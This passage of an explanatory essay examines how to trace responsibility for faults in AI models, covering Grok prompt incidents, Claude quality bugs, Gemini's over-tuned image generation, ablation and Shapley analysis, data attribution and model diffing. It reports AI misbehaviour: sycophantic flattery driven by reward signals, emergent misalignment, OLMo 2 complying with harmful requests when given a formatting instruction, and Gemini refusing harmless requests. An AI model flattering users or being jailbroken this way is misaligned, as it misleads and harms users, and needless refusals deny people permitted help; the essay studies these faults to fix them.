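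Ablation is a stronger method than comparing dates, and it takes little compute for a prompt because the model needs no retraining. But xAI published its conclusions without the results, and it left out awkward context. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend the company had deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. The Decoder links the outburst to that instruction and describes the instruction as one of a series of prompt changes that pushed Grok to the political right.

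The deliberate instruction and the old lines may have caused the behavior together. xAI could test this by running the July prompt with both, with each alone and with neither. If the old lines alone were enough, the main failure was in maintenance. If Grok behaved this way only when both were present, whoever approved the new instruction shares causal responsibility, and an accident with old code is only part of the explanation.

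Outsiders can't reconstruct the history of the old lines either. Gruber (2025) recalls that after the May incident, xAI promoted publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub as a reason to trust it. He quotes Willison, who found that the line about offending people was missing from the published history. Willison considers xAI's manual process for posting updates inadequate and suggests automating it. The public record doesn't show who wrote the line, when xAI stopped using it or why it was still in the code.

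In a later statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname and searched the web when users asked for one. The search turned up a viral meme about "MechaHitler", and xAI changed the prompt again. The earlier failure had come back through the public web, so removing the faulty instructions could not remove every trace of it. The goblins in GPT-5.5, by contrast, came from OpenAI's own training data.

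### Several faults that looked like one

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three unrelated bugs that the company eventually found in the systems that run the model. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output of three models from 25 August, for between four days and just over a week. The third, a compiler error, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

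Nobody could have found these causes by studying how Anthropic trained Claude, because the model had not learned anything new. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, listed two bugs on 9 September. Anthropic had found a third by the time it published its postmortem on 17 September, so stopping at the first plausible explanation would have fixed only part of the problem.

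Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's reasons for missing the bugs. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Those rules protect users but make it harder to trace a fault that appears only in certain conversations. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs, but it does not say which teams made or reviewed the changes that introduced them.

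The next spring it happened again with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, covers three changes, each with a reason behind it:

- **Less thinking by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
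- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for over an hour, by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **Shorter messages.** On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited most final responses to 100 words and text between actions to 25. It removed the instruction on 20 April after finding that it hurt coding.

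The first two changes were live together for twelve days, and the third arrived six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. The changes could still have felt like one long decline to a user, especially as they affected different groups of people. Stella Laurenzo, who audited 6,852 Claude Code session files, found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) notes that her findings fit Anthropic's explanation closely, although the company did not confirm all of them.

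The bug that cleared the model's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change in how the tool displayed the model's thinking, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. So an investigator may fail to reproduce a fault because another team has unknowingly hidden the evidence.

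The instruction about length had passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so whoever wrote those changes may share causal responsibility. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release riskier changes gradually.

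Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. The March change is consistent with that statement because it didn't alter the model itself, but this would probably not reassure a user who got worse code. The company deliberately reduced the product's reasoning to make waits much shorter, after its own tests had shown that this slightly lowered intelligence.

### Gemini's images and an aim applied too widely

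Google had a fault more like the goblins in February 2024. Three weeks after Google let users of its Gemini chatbot create images of people, Gemini produced images that misrepresented the race of historical figures, and Google paused the feature (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The next day Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

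Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Raghavan adds that the model became far more cautious "over time" than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests.

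As with the Nerdy reward, a reasonable aim had effects beyond the cases people had in mind. The similarity may end there, because Raghavan doesn't say whether the "tuning" meant training, hidden instructions or both. He also gives no test results and doesn't explain what made the model more cautious. An investigator would need all of this to decide whether the people who trained the model or those who built the feature made the mistake. Nor does Raghavan say whether anyone tried historical requests before the launch. Whether they did bears more directly on blame, because such a test would have been easy.

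### The decisions that companies leave out

These cases include only faults that reached users and that companies chose to explain. A fault that stops a launch may leave a much smaller public record. One example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The published cases still show that tracing different kinds of causes requires different records.

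| Kind of cause | Case | Decision still unexplained | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's edit | Grok, May 2025 | Who changed the prompt, and why | Access logs; the text of the edit |
| Old instruction reactivated | Grok, July 2025 | Who wrote the old lines, and why they stayed in the code | Full prompt history; review of the code update |
| Several separate faults | Claude, 2025 and 2026 | Who approved each change | Release dates for every model and platform |
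| Reward spreading beyond its setting | OpenAI's goblins | Who chose to reuse the responses as training examples | The origin of each SFT example |
| Aim applied too widely | Gemini, February 2024 | Who set the limits of the tuning, and what they tested | Tuning instructions; test prompts |

Some cases could belong in more than one row. The July Grok incident may have involved a new instruction as well as the old ones, and the Claude Code faults included a deliberate choice, a programming error and a prompt edit. The GPT-4o update may also fit several rows, if new changes added to flattery from earlier training.

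A company also has an interest in which cause it reports. Blaming an unauthorised edit puts the responsibility on one employee, while blaming old code suggests that nobody chose the behaviour. Either explanation may be true, but both draw attention away from the managers who decide how easily one person can change a prompt and how much time engineers get to remove old code.

None of the companies names the people who made the decisions, and there are decent reasons not to. Naming a junior engineer could expose her to abuse over a mistake that several reviewers also missed, and it might make her colleagues less willing to report their own mistakes. But a company can explain a decision without naming anyone, as Anthropic does for the March change to Claude Code. It describes the complaint that prompted the change, the test results and why it accepted the trade-off, so readers can judge whether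 the choice was reasonable at the time. xAI gives the time of the May edit to Grok to within minutes but gives no reason for it.

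## Measuring how much each change contributed

A lab has to record the reason for a change when it makes the change, because the reason is hard to recover months later. The record also has to be exact enough for an investigator to rebuild the model without that change, which is the most direct way to find out what the change did.

### Records that let a lab rebuild a model

A lab needs to keep every version of the training data, reward signals and their weights, code, system prompt and starting checkpoint, along with the settings and results of its experiments. Each change also needs a stated reason and an owner who can answer questions about it. When an engineer lowers a reward weight from 0.7 to 0.5, she could write a useful entry in a few minutes by giving her name, the problem she hoped to fix, the tests she ran before and after, and any objection from a colleague.

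A name alone doesn't identify a version, because the contents behind it can change. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers repeated the post-training recipe of OLMo 2 on their own starting models, using one saved version of the developers' code. That version lacked a settings file, so they copied it from another version. They matched their settings to a logged run of 2,905 steps, but the dataset name in that log now redirects to another name. A redirect could also lead to an edited copy. A lab can guard against this by storing a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do.

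OLMo's developers publish their data, code and checkpoints. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) reports that this let outside researchers change one component and measure the effect against the official checkpoints. A company can do the same in private if its records are good enough, but they have to go back further than the last release. A log that began with HH would leave out LUPO, which may explain why the previous version of GPT-4o was already flattering people.

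### Why testing one change at a time fails

Suppose an update has three changes. F adds a reward signal based on user feedback, M changes the memory feature, and D brings in fresher data. OpenAI listed these changes for its April 2025 update, but the numbers below are invented. The team builds a model for each of the eight combinations of changes and records how many percentage points each combination adds to the share of sycophantic replies, compared with the old model.

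| Changes included | Added sycophancy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| F | 2 |
| M | 1 |
| D | 1 |
| F and M | 10 |
| F and D | 6 |
| M and D | 2 |
| F, M and D | 30 |

If the team tests each change alone, it finds increases of 2, 1 and 1 points. These add up to 4, which leaves 26 of the 30 points unexplained. A company that approves any change adding no more than 2 points would approve all three.

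Ablation starts from the full update and removes one change at a time. Without F, sycophancy rises by 2 points instead of 30, so removing F cuts it by 28. Removing M cuts it by 24, and removing D cuts it by 20. Each figure correctly measures how much the lab would reduce sycophancy by dropping that change and keeping the rest. But the cuts add up to 72 points, more than the 30 the update added, because the sum counts the same interaction effects more than once.

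The full table lets us separate those effects. F and M together add 7 points more than they do separately, which could happen if the signal rewards agreement and the model can use memory to infer what the user would like to hear. F and D together add 3 extra points, and M and D add none. These extra points and the 4 points from the separate changes add up to 14. The other 16 points appear only when all three changes are present.

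D, the fresher data, does almost nothing alone, yet dropping it would remove two-thirds of the problem. If it is the easiest change to reverse, the lab might sensibly start there to fix the problem, but that wouldn't make the data team mainly responsible.

### Dividing the total with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Applying it to the update means adding the changes one at a time, crediting each with the increase that follows, and averaging each change's credits over every possible order.

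| Order of adding | Credit to F | Credit to M | Credit to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, M, D | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| F, D, M | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| M, F, D | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| M, D, F | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| D, F, M | 5 | 24 | 1 |
| D, M, F | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 12.3 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

In the first row, F takes the total from 0 to 2, M takes it from 2 to 10, and D takes it from 10 to 30. The credits in every row add up to 30, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. For n changes, the share of change i is

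φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other changes, |S| is the number of changes in the set, and v is the measured increase. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i.

Shapley showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two changes that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares, and a change that never makes any difference must get nothing. If the lab adds the scores from two tests, each change's share of the combined score must be the sum of its shares on the separate tests.

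Together, these conditions force the rule to split each interaction equally among the changes that take part in it. F gets its own 2 points, half of the 7 it shares with M, half of the 3 it shares with D, and a third of the 16 that all three share, for a total of 12.3. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that F was really responsible for more than a third of an effect that needs all three changes.

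The shares also depend on how people divide up the work in the log. Suppose the fresher data arrived as two batches from two engineers, and neither batch had any effect without the other. Each batch would get 5.5 points, raising the data's total from 7.8 to 11, while F's share would fall to 10.5 and M's to 8.5. The model is the same, but the data team now looks more responsible because it kept more detailed records. A lab that uses Shapley values should decide what counts as one change before anyone knows the result.

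Training also involves chance, so two runs of the same recipe won't score exactly the same. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the lab runs each combination once, the difference between F's share and M's also has a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured gap is 2.5 points, so the lab couldn't confidently say which change contributed more.

Even precise shares wouldn't establish fault. The engineer behind F might have tested everything the company asked her to test, while the person behind D, whose share is smaller, concealed a bad result.

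### Counting how many other choices had to change

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the update failed its safety test, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

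Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five supporters had voted for the opponent, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Here k, the number of other votes that must change before a given vote becomes decisive, is 5, so each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. When the actual vote is 6–5, k is 0 and each member of the majority has a degree of 1. These degrees aren't shares of a whole, since the degrees of the six majority members add up to 6.

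In the invented update, each change's degree depends on the lab's threshold for failing an update. If an update fails when it adds at least 20 points, removing any one of the three changes would have let it pass, so each has a degree of 1. If the threshold is 5 points, F still has a degree of 1, because M and D add only 2 points without it. M has a degree of 1/2, because F and D still add 6 points without it, so removing M changes the result only if D has also been removed. By the same reasoning, D has a degree of 1/2.

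The measure counts how many choices would have to change, regardless of their size. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter with one vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even though another voter controls 1,000 votes, provided the second voter could have split them. For the same reason, a tiny adjustment to a reward weight could look surprisingly important.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what he knows when he acts. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so they don't offer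 the number as a measure of moral blame.

### Reducing the number of training runs

Testing every combination of k changes, which statisticians call a full factorial design, takes 2ᵏ versions of the model. Three changes need eight versions, ten need 1,024, and repeating each run to average out chance multiplies the number of runs. No lab would retrain a leading model that many times to explain one bad update. But changing system prompts and memory settings requires no retraining, so a lab can test all eight combinations of three such settings on the same checkpoint.

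For changes to training, a lab could test only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. In the invented example, it might build only F, M, D and the full update. It would then estimate F's effect as the average of the two versions with F minus the average of the two without it: (2 + 30)/2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 15. The other four combinations give an estimate of (10 + 6)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = 7. F's true average effect across all the combinations is 11. Its Shapley value is slightly higher because that rule weights the combinations differently. Both estimates are wrong because neither set of four can separate F's effect from the interaction between M and D. Fractional designs work well when interactions are small, but a lab investigating a trait that no single change explains has good reason to expect large ones.

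Another option is to run every combination on a small model, but a small model may learn different things from the same changes. For instance, it might be too weak to make much use of memory, so the interaction between F and M would hardly appear. Huang and Cai's poor results in predicting one model's failures from another's suggest that this is a real risk. Small models are better for finding interactions worth testing in the full-sized model than for dividing up responsibility there.

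A lab can also merge weights by training one copy of the starting checkpoint for each change, recording how the parameters moved in each copy, and adding those movements together in any combination. With ten changes, ten training runs would yield 1,024 models to test. But merging misses interactions between changes because each copy learned without the other changes. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model that knew more about the user would have written different replies, and the feedback signal would have rewarded different things. Adding large movements together can also damage the model in ways that joint training would not.

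Published experiments rarely vary several parts of training at once. *Value Drifts* comes fairly close by separating the effect of the post-training algorithm from that of the dataset on the values a model expresses. A lab investigating an incident could start from the released version, remove each change in turn, and then test combinations of the ones that made a difference. That would take far fewer than 1,024 runs, but it could miss changes that substitute for each other. If either of two signals is enough to cause flattery, the flattery will persist when only one is removed, so neither will appear to contribute.

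### Tracing a trait to training examples

Some methods start from the finished model and need no retraining except to check the results. One family of these, training-data attribution, estimates which examples contributed most to a trait. Ideally, researchers would remove each example and retrain the model, but *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes this as infeasible. Influence functions instead approximate the effect of removing an example, and Anthropic has worked on scaling them to large language models.

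The inputs are the trained model, its training examples and a numerical score for the trait, φ. The estimated influence of an example z is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇φ describes how the trait score would change with a tiny change in each of the model's parameters, and ∇L(z) describes the same for the model's error on example z. H, the Hessian, describes how those slopes change as the parameters move, and dividing by it corrects for some parameters being easier to shift than others. Giving z more weight in training would shift the parameters, and the formula estimates how much that shift would raise or lower the trait score. The Hessian is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

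Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked such estimates by retraining. Training OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice made it give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They asked the model 44 questions ten times each and had another model judge the answers. Then they ranked the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and trained again. They averaged the results over 12 runs with different random seeds and data orders.

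The original model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the examples that look worst to a reader aren't necessarily the ones that cause misaligned answers.

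This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, but the remaining four-fifths of the data were enough to produce most of the trait. The choice of examples made a bigger difference when the model was trained on small subsets. One selection of 5% of the examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%. An example can matter a lot in a small training set but very little when thousands of others have the same effect. Whoever collected the most influential fifth could therefore fairly say that removing it would have changed little.

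Redundancy is also a technical problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that attribution gets less accurate when the training data contain duplicated information or distractors. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a score describes only the training run it came from, and the ranking may not carry over to another seed. *LoRIF* (2026) averages over several seeds to reduce this problem, but its test of removing single examples used GPT-2 small, a very old and tiny model, and involved 50 removals from a set of 1,024. Paulo and colleagues found that scores computed on one model helped filter data for others, but worked best on the model they came from.

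Another weakness of influence functions is that they can pick out training data that resembles an answer's wording rather than data related to the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech, and the ordinary method linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The paper's method instead measures influence on a direction inside the model that represents the trait, and it found data about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. This should help with sycophancy, since a flattering reply about a business plan is also full of words about business.

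Attribution methods don't solve the problem of dividing up a total, either. Data Shapley applies the Shapley rule to training examples. It has the same fairness conditions as the original rule, and it also doesn't measure fault. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute and approximates the values during training. Similar methods now exist for reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies attribution to the replies that a model writes during training.

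### A harmful habit traced to preference data

Most of these experiments use data that researchers deliberately spoiled, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigates a fault that arose by accident. The company, which studies the inner workings of AI models, noticed that OLMo 2 became more willing to help with harmful requests during preference training, but only when the request included a formatting instruction. For example, the model would refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, then comply if the user asked for no more than 50 words.

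The researchers collected 150 such requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. For each pair in the preference data, they likewise subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the chosen one. They suspected that the pairs whose differences aligned most closely with the harmful direction had contributed to the change.

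Retraining without the 30,000 most suspect of the dataset's 378,000 pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, which confirmed the suspicion. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies in those pairs instead cut it by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the replies, and removing all the data from the four worst cut the behaviour by 84%. Like the ablation results for F, M and D, these percentages overlap, so they can't be added up or treated as shares.

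Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. The $30 excludes building the direction and retraining the model, and the other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. Even so, the cost is low enough that a lab would struggle to justify never scoring its data.

The fault was also fairly easy to recognise once somebody had found the right pairs, because in the top-ranked examples the chosen reply complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. Flattery may be harder to find and filter out, as Blank and colleagues discovered with OLMo 3.

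### Predicting a trait before training

A lab would rather find a problem before training the model, and one way to do this is with a persona vector. This is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, like the one Yang and colleagues built for sycophancy by comparing activations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a researcher can extract a persona vector automatically from just a written description of the trait.

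She can then compare each training reply, y, with the reply the model would have written to the same prompt anyway, y′:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt and a gives the activations. A high score means that the training reply shows more of the trait than the model's own reply, so training on it should push the model towards the trait. A version that needs less compute leaves out y′ and scores the training reply alone, much as Yang and colleagues did. But a reply can then score highly even when it resembles what the model already writes, and training on it will change the model very little.

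Kowal and colleagues show mathematically that both scores roughly approximate influence on a concept. Both are also much faster to compute than ordinary influence functions, which took 1,161 seconds on 1,000 examples. The comparison with the model's own replies took 142 seconds, and the faster version took 57. In a more realistic test, they trained a model on a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Its score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its score for "evil" replies rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained only on the 5% of examples that the fastest method rated safest, the model had the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8.

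The fast methods do badly when the harmful data look nothing like the trait they produce. Some of Kowal and colleagues' models became more "evil" after training on school mathematics that contained mistakes, and the method that used the least compute sometimes failed completely to find the responsible examples.

A persona vector may also detect a trait that long predates the change under investigation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in OLMo 3's pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Later training mostly strengthened or weakened existing directions. The data from the latest update may therefore score highly for flattery because they amplify a tendency that an earlier team's training introduced.

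Persona vectors require the lab to name a trait first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead search preference data for anything the model might learn. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They group related features, find which groups are more active in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones, and predict that training will strengthen those groups. They also look for differences that appear only with certain kinds of prompt.

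The researchers tested the predictions on a Llama model, using the preference data made for OLMo 3. Across the whole dataset, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). For behaviour tied to particular prompts, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, R² was 0.58. They measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset, so the match might be worse for real users' questions.

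The weaker predictions are arguably more useful for finding flattery. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same work, general tests showed almost no overall rise in sycophancy. But the trained model had begun to praise users who sent it nonsensical or falsely profound ideas about physics, while the earlier checkpoint had replied neutrally. Goodfire found the problem through its search, but its fixes only partly removed it. Blank and colleagues had found that the same preference data made OLMo 3 much quicker to abandon correct answers, so Goodfire's near-zero overall result may partly reflect its choice of tests or the different starting model.

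As a further check, Bhalla and colleagues planted references to goblins in 5% of the training data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its replies to one set of test prompts, and their methods could greatly reduce these mentions. References to goblins are easy to spot, and Goodfire sells a product based on this research, so an independent test on a less obvious trait would be more persuasive.

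A method can also predict many changes well by detecting a single broad one. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used only the preference data to predict which values OLMo 3 would express more or less after training. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.741. But a version of the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, adds that most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, so the method was probably detecting that shift rather than hundreds of separate changes in values.

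*Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a longer write-up of this research, makes a more basic objection to attribution. OLMo 3 learned to go along with users' psychotic beliefs during preference training. The preference pair with the highest attribution score favoured compliance, but the pair with the lowest score favoured refusal. Some example will always be the most influential, so finding it doesn't explain why the model followed that example and not the opposing ones. An investigator who finds one damning training example has identified a plausible contributor, but hasn't shown that removing it would have changed the model's behaviour.

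### Comparing two versions of a model

Model comparison, or model diffing, looks for any differences between two versions of a model. The usual alternative is testing, which finds only the traits somebody thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens model diffing to version control, which lets programmers review the changed lines instead of rereading the whole program. This analogy makes model diffing sound a little easier than it is, because a change in a model's parameters is much harder to read than a changed line of code.

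The simplest method is to give both versions the same prompts and ask another language model to describe how their replies differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an improved form of this method with one based on sparse autoencoders. The two performed about equally well, and the simpler one tended to find broader differences in behaviour. The result isn't final, because there was no agreed way to judge such methods and the researchers had to propose their own criteria. Still, it suggests that a lab without specialist tools has little excuse for not comparing versions.

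Other methods can find changes that don't show up in the replies. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on a collection of ordinary text and records the probability each gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It then makes a short list of the tokens whose probabilities changed most, for a person to read. A model trained to flatter might give slightly more probability to words of praise, even in a news article. The method did significantly better than an earlier one at detecting hidden training objectives. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports similar clues inside the models.

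Part of this success may come from how researchers make their test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that a planted trait can be easy or hard to read depending on the training method and how researchers generated the data. The choice of reference model also matters. A method that easily finds a trait taught by one narrow dataset could miss the same trait after a broad update with many goals.

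The tools can also produce false differences between models. A crosscoder, for example, learns one set of features for both models and identifies those that appear in only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case where one way of training the crosscoder encouraged such exclusive features and a slightly different way produced none, which means some of the apparent differences came from the tool.

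Even a real difference may come from the prompts used in the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check for this. The researcher adapts a sparse autoencoder first to the old model reading the new training data, then to the new model reading the old data, and finally to the new model reading the new data. Only features that first appear in the last step are likely to have come from the new training.

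None of this shows how much each change in an update contributed to the effect. To measure that, a lab still has to build versions of the model that contain one change without another.

### Auditing the reward signals

To audit reward signals, an auditor needs the signals, their weights, and pairs of replies to the same prompt, one with the trait and one without. The auditor scores both replies with each signal and checks whether it consistently scores one kind higher. OpenAI's goblin audit and Shapira and colleagues' tests of public reward models worked roughly this way.

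Rewards have one convenient property. When the total is a weighted sum, an auditor can divide the gap between two replies exactly. In the invented business plan example, after the engineers added the thumbs signal, the flattering reply beat the candid one by 0.80 to 0.78. Multiplying each signal's preference for the flattering reply by its weight gives:

- Quality: 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.21
- Liking: 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4) = +0.15
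- Thumbs: 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.08

These contributions add up to the gap of 0.02. Adding the thumbs signal made the flattering reply win, but the older liking signal favours flattery almost twice as strongly. Investigators who ask what changed will find the engineer who added the thumbs signal, while those who ask why the system favours flattery will first find whoever introduced the liking signal years earlier.

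The division is exact only for the reward. A small gap in reward can have a large effect on behaviour if the lab trains hard. The model's replies also change during training, so a signal that looked harmless at the start can begin to favour flattery later. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on replies from several checkpoints. She also has to check that the paired replies differ in little besides the trait, since a flattering reply is often longer and warmer as well. An audit of rewards will miss flattery that came from supervised fine-tuning or a system prompt.

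### The missing reasons

Goodfire used these methods to trace a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 to a stage of training, then to particular pairs of replies, and finally to four of the twenty models that wrote the replies. A lab with good records could probably find out within a day who chose those four models.

The lab still couldn't tell from the data why that person had chosen the four models. She may have wanted a variety of writing styles and assumed that somebody else was checking for safety. She may have known that the models complied too readily and thought this would correct for another model's needless refusals. Or her manager may have ignored her request for another week of testing. The same dataset and settings would have produced the same model in each case, so retraining can't distinguish between these explanations. Only a note or message from the time could do that, and if nobody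 wrote one, the lab has to rely on what people remember after they know how it turned out.

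## What accident research says about failures with many causes

Accident investigators have the same problem with memory. They arrive when everybody already knows about the crash or the explosion, and they have to work out why earlier choices seemed sensible to the people who made them. Researchers have spent decades studying how such choices combine into disasters. Most of their examples are reactors, ferries and spacecraft, but the theories can also apply when nobody dies. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* uses them to study engineering projects that ran late, cost too much or missed their objectives.

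Serious accidents often require several failures at once. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of AI agents, draws on 42 public records of robot accidents. In every accident with more than one failure, all of the failures were necessary. Likewise, the hypothetical update that combined user feedback, memory and fresher data needs all three changes to cause a failure if the lab sets its limit at 20 points. The records may exaggerate the pattern, though, because investigators who have found enough failures to explain an accident have little reason to look for others that weren't needed.

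Researchers disagree about why the failures come together. The disagreement matters in practice because the assumptions behind an investigator's method influence the results, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out.

### Unexpected interactions and hidden weaknesses

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he applies the theory to systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argues that in systems with both properties, small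 failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. He calls these accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow doubts that trying harder can prevent such accidents. He recommends redesigning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back or abandoning them.

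In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) puts more emphasis on earlier decisions by managers and designers. He distinguishes active failures, which have an immediate effect and usually involve front-line staff such as pilots or control-room operators, from latent failures, which can lie dormant for years until something triggers them. Senior people have more opportunity to create latent failures because their decisions affect everyone below them.

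The plan for a safety test at Chernobyl in 1986 required operators to switch off the reactor's emergency cooling. When the reactor became unstable during the test, they improvised and disabled its remaining defences. The operators made serious mistakes, but the plan had already removed an important protection.

Reason also cites an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the others came from maintenance or managers' decisions.

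Reason later illustrated his theory with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, and its holes are weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random, and harm gets through when they line up. A company can therefore make accidents rarer by adding defences, provided that the new ones don't have the same weaknesses as the old ones.

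### How people get used to danger

Latent failures don't explain why people sometimes carry on after noticing a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but it was 36°F at liftoff. Vaughan said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules to stay on schedule.

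Records at the National Archives changed Vaughan's mind. According to *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had repeatedly recommended flying after earlier missions came back with damaged O-rings. When they first found unexpected damage, they concluded that a second ring would work if the first one failed, so the shuttle was safe to fly. That decision became a precedent for accepting more damage on later flights. Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which people officially reclassify evidence that something is wrong as acceptable, one small step at a time.

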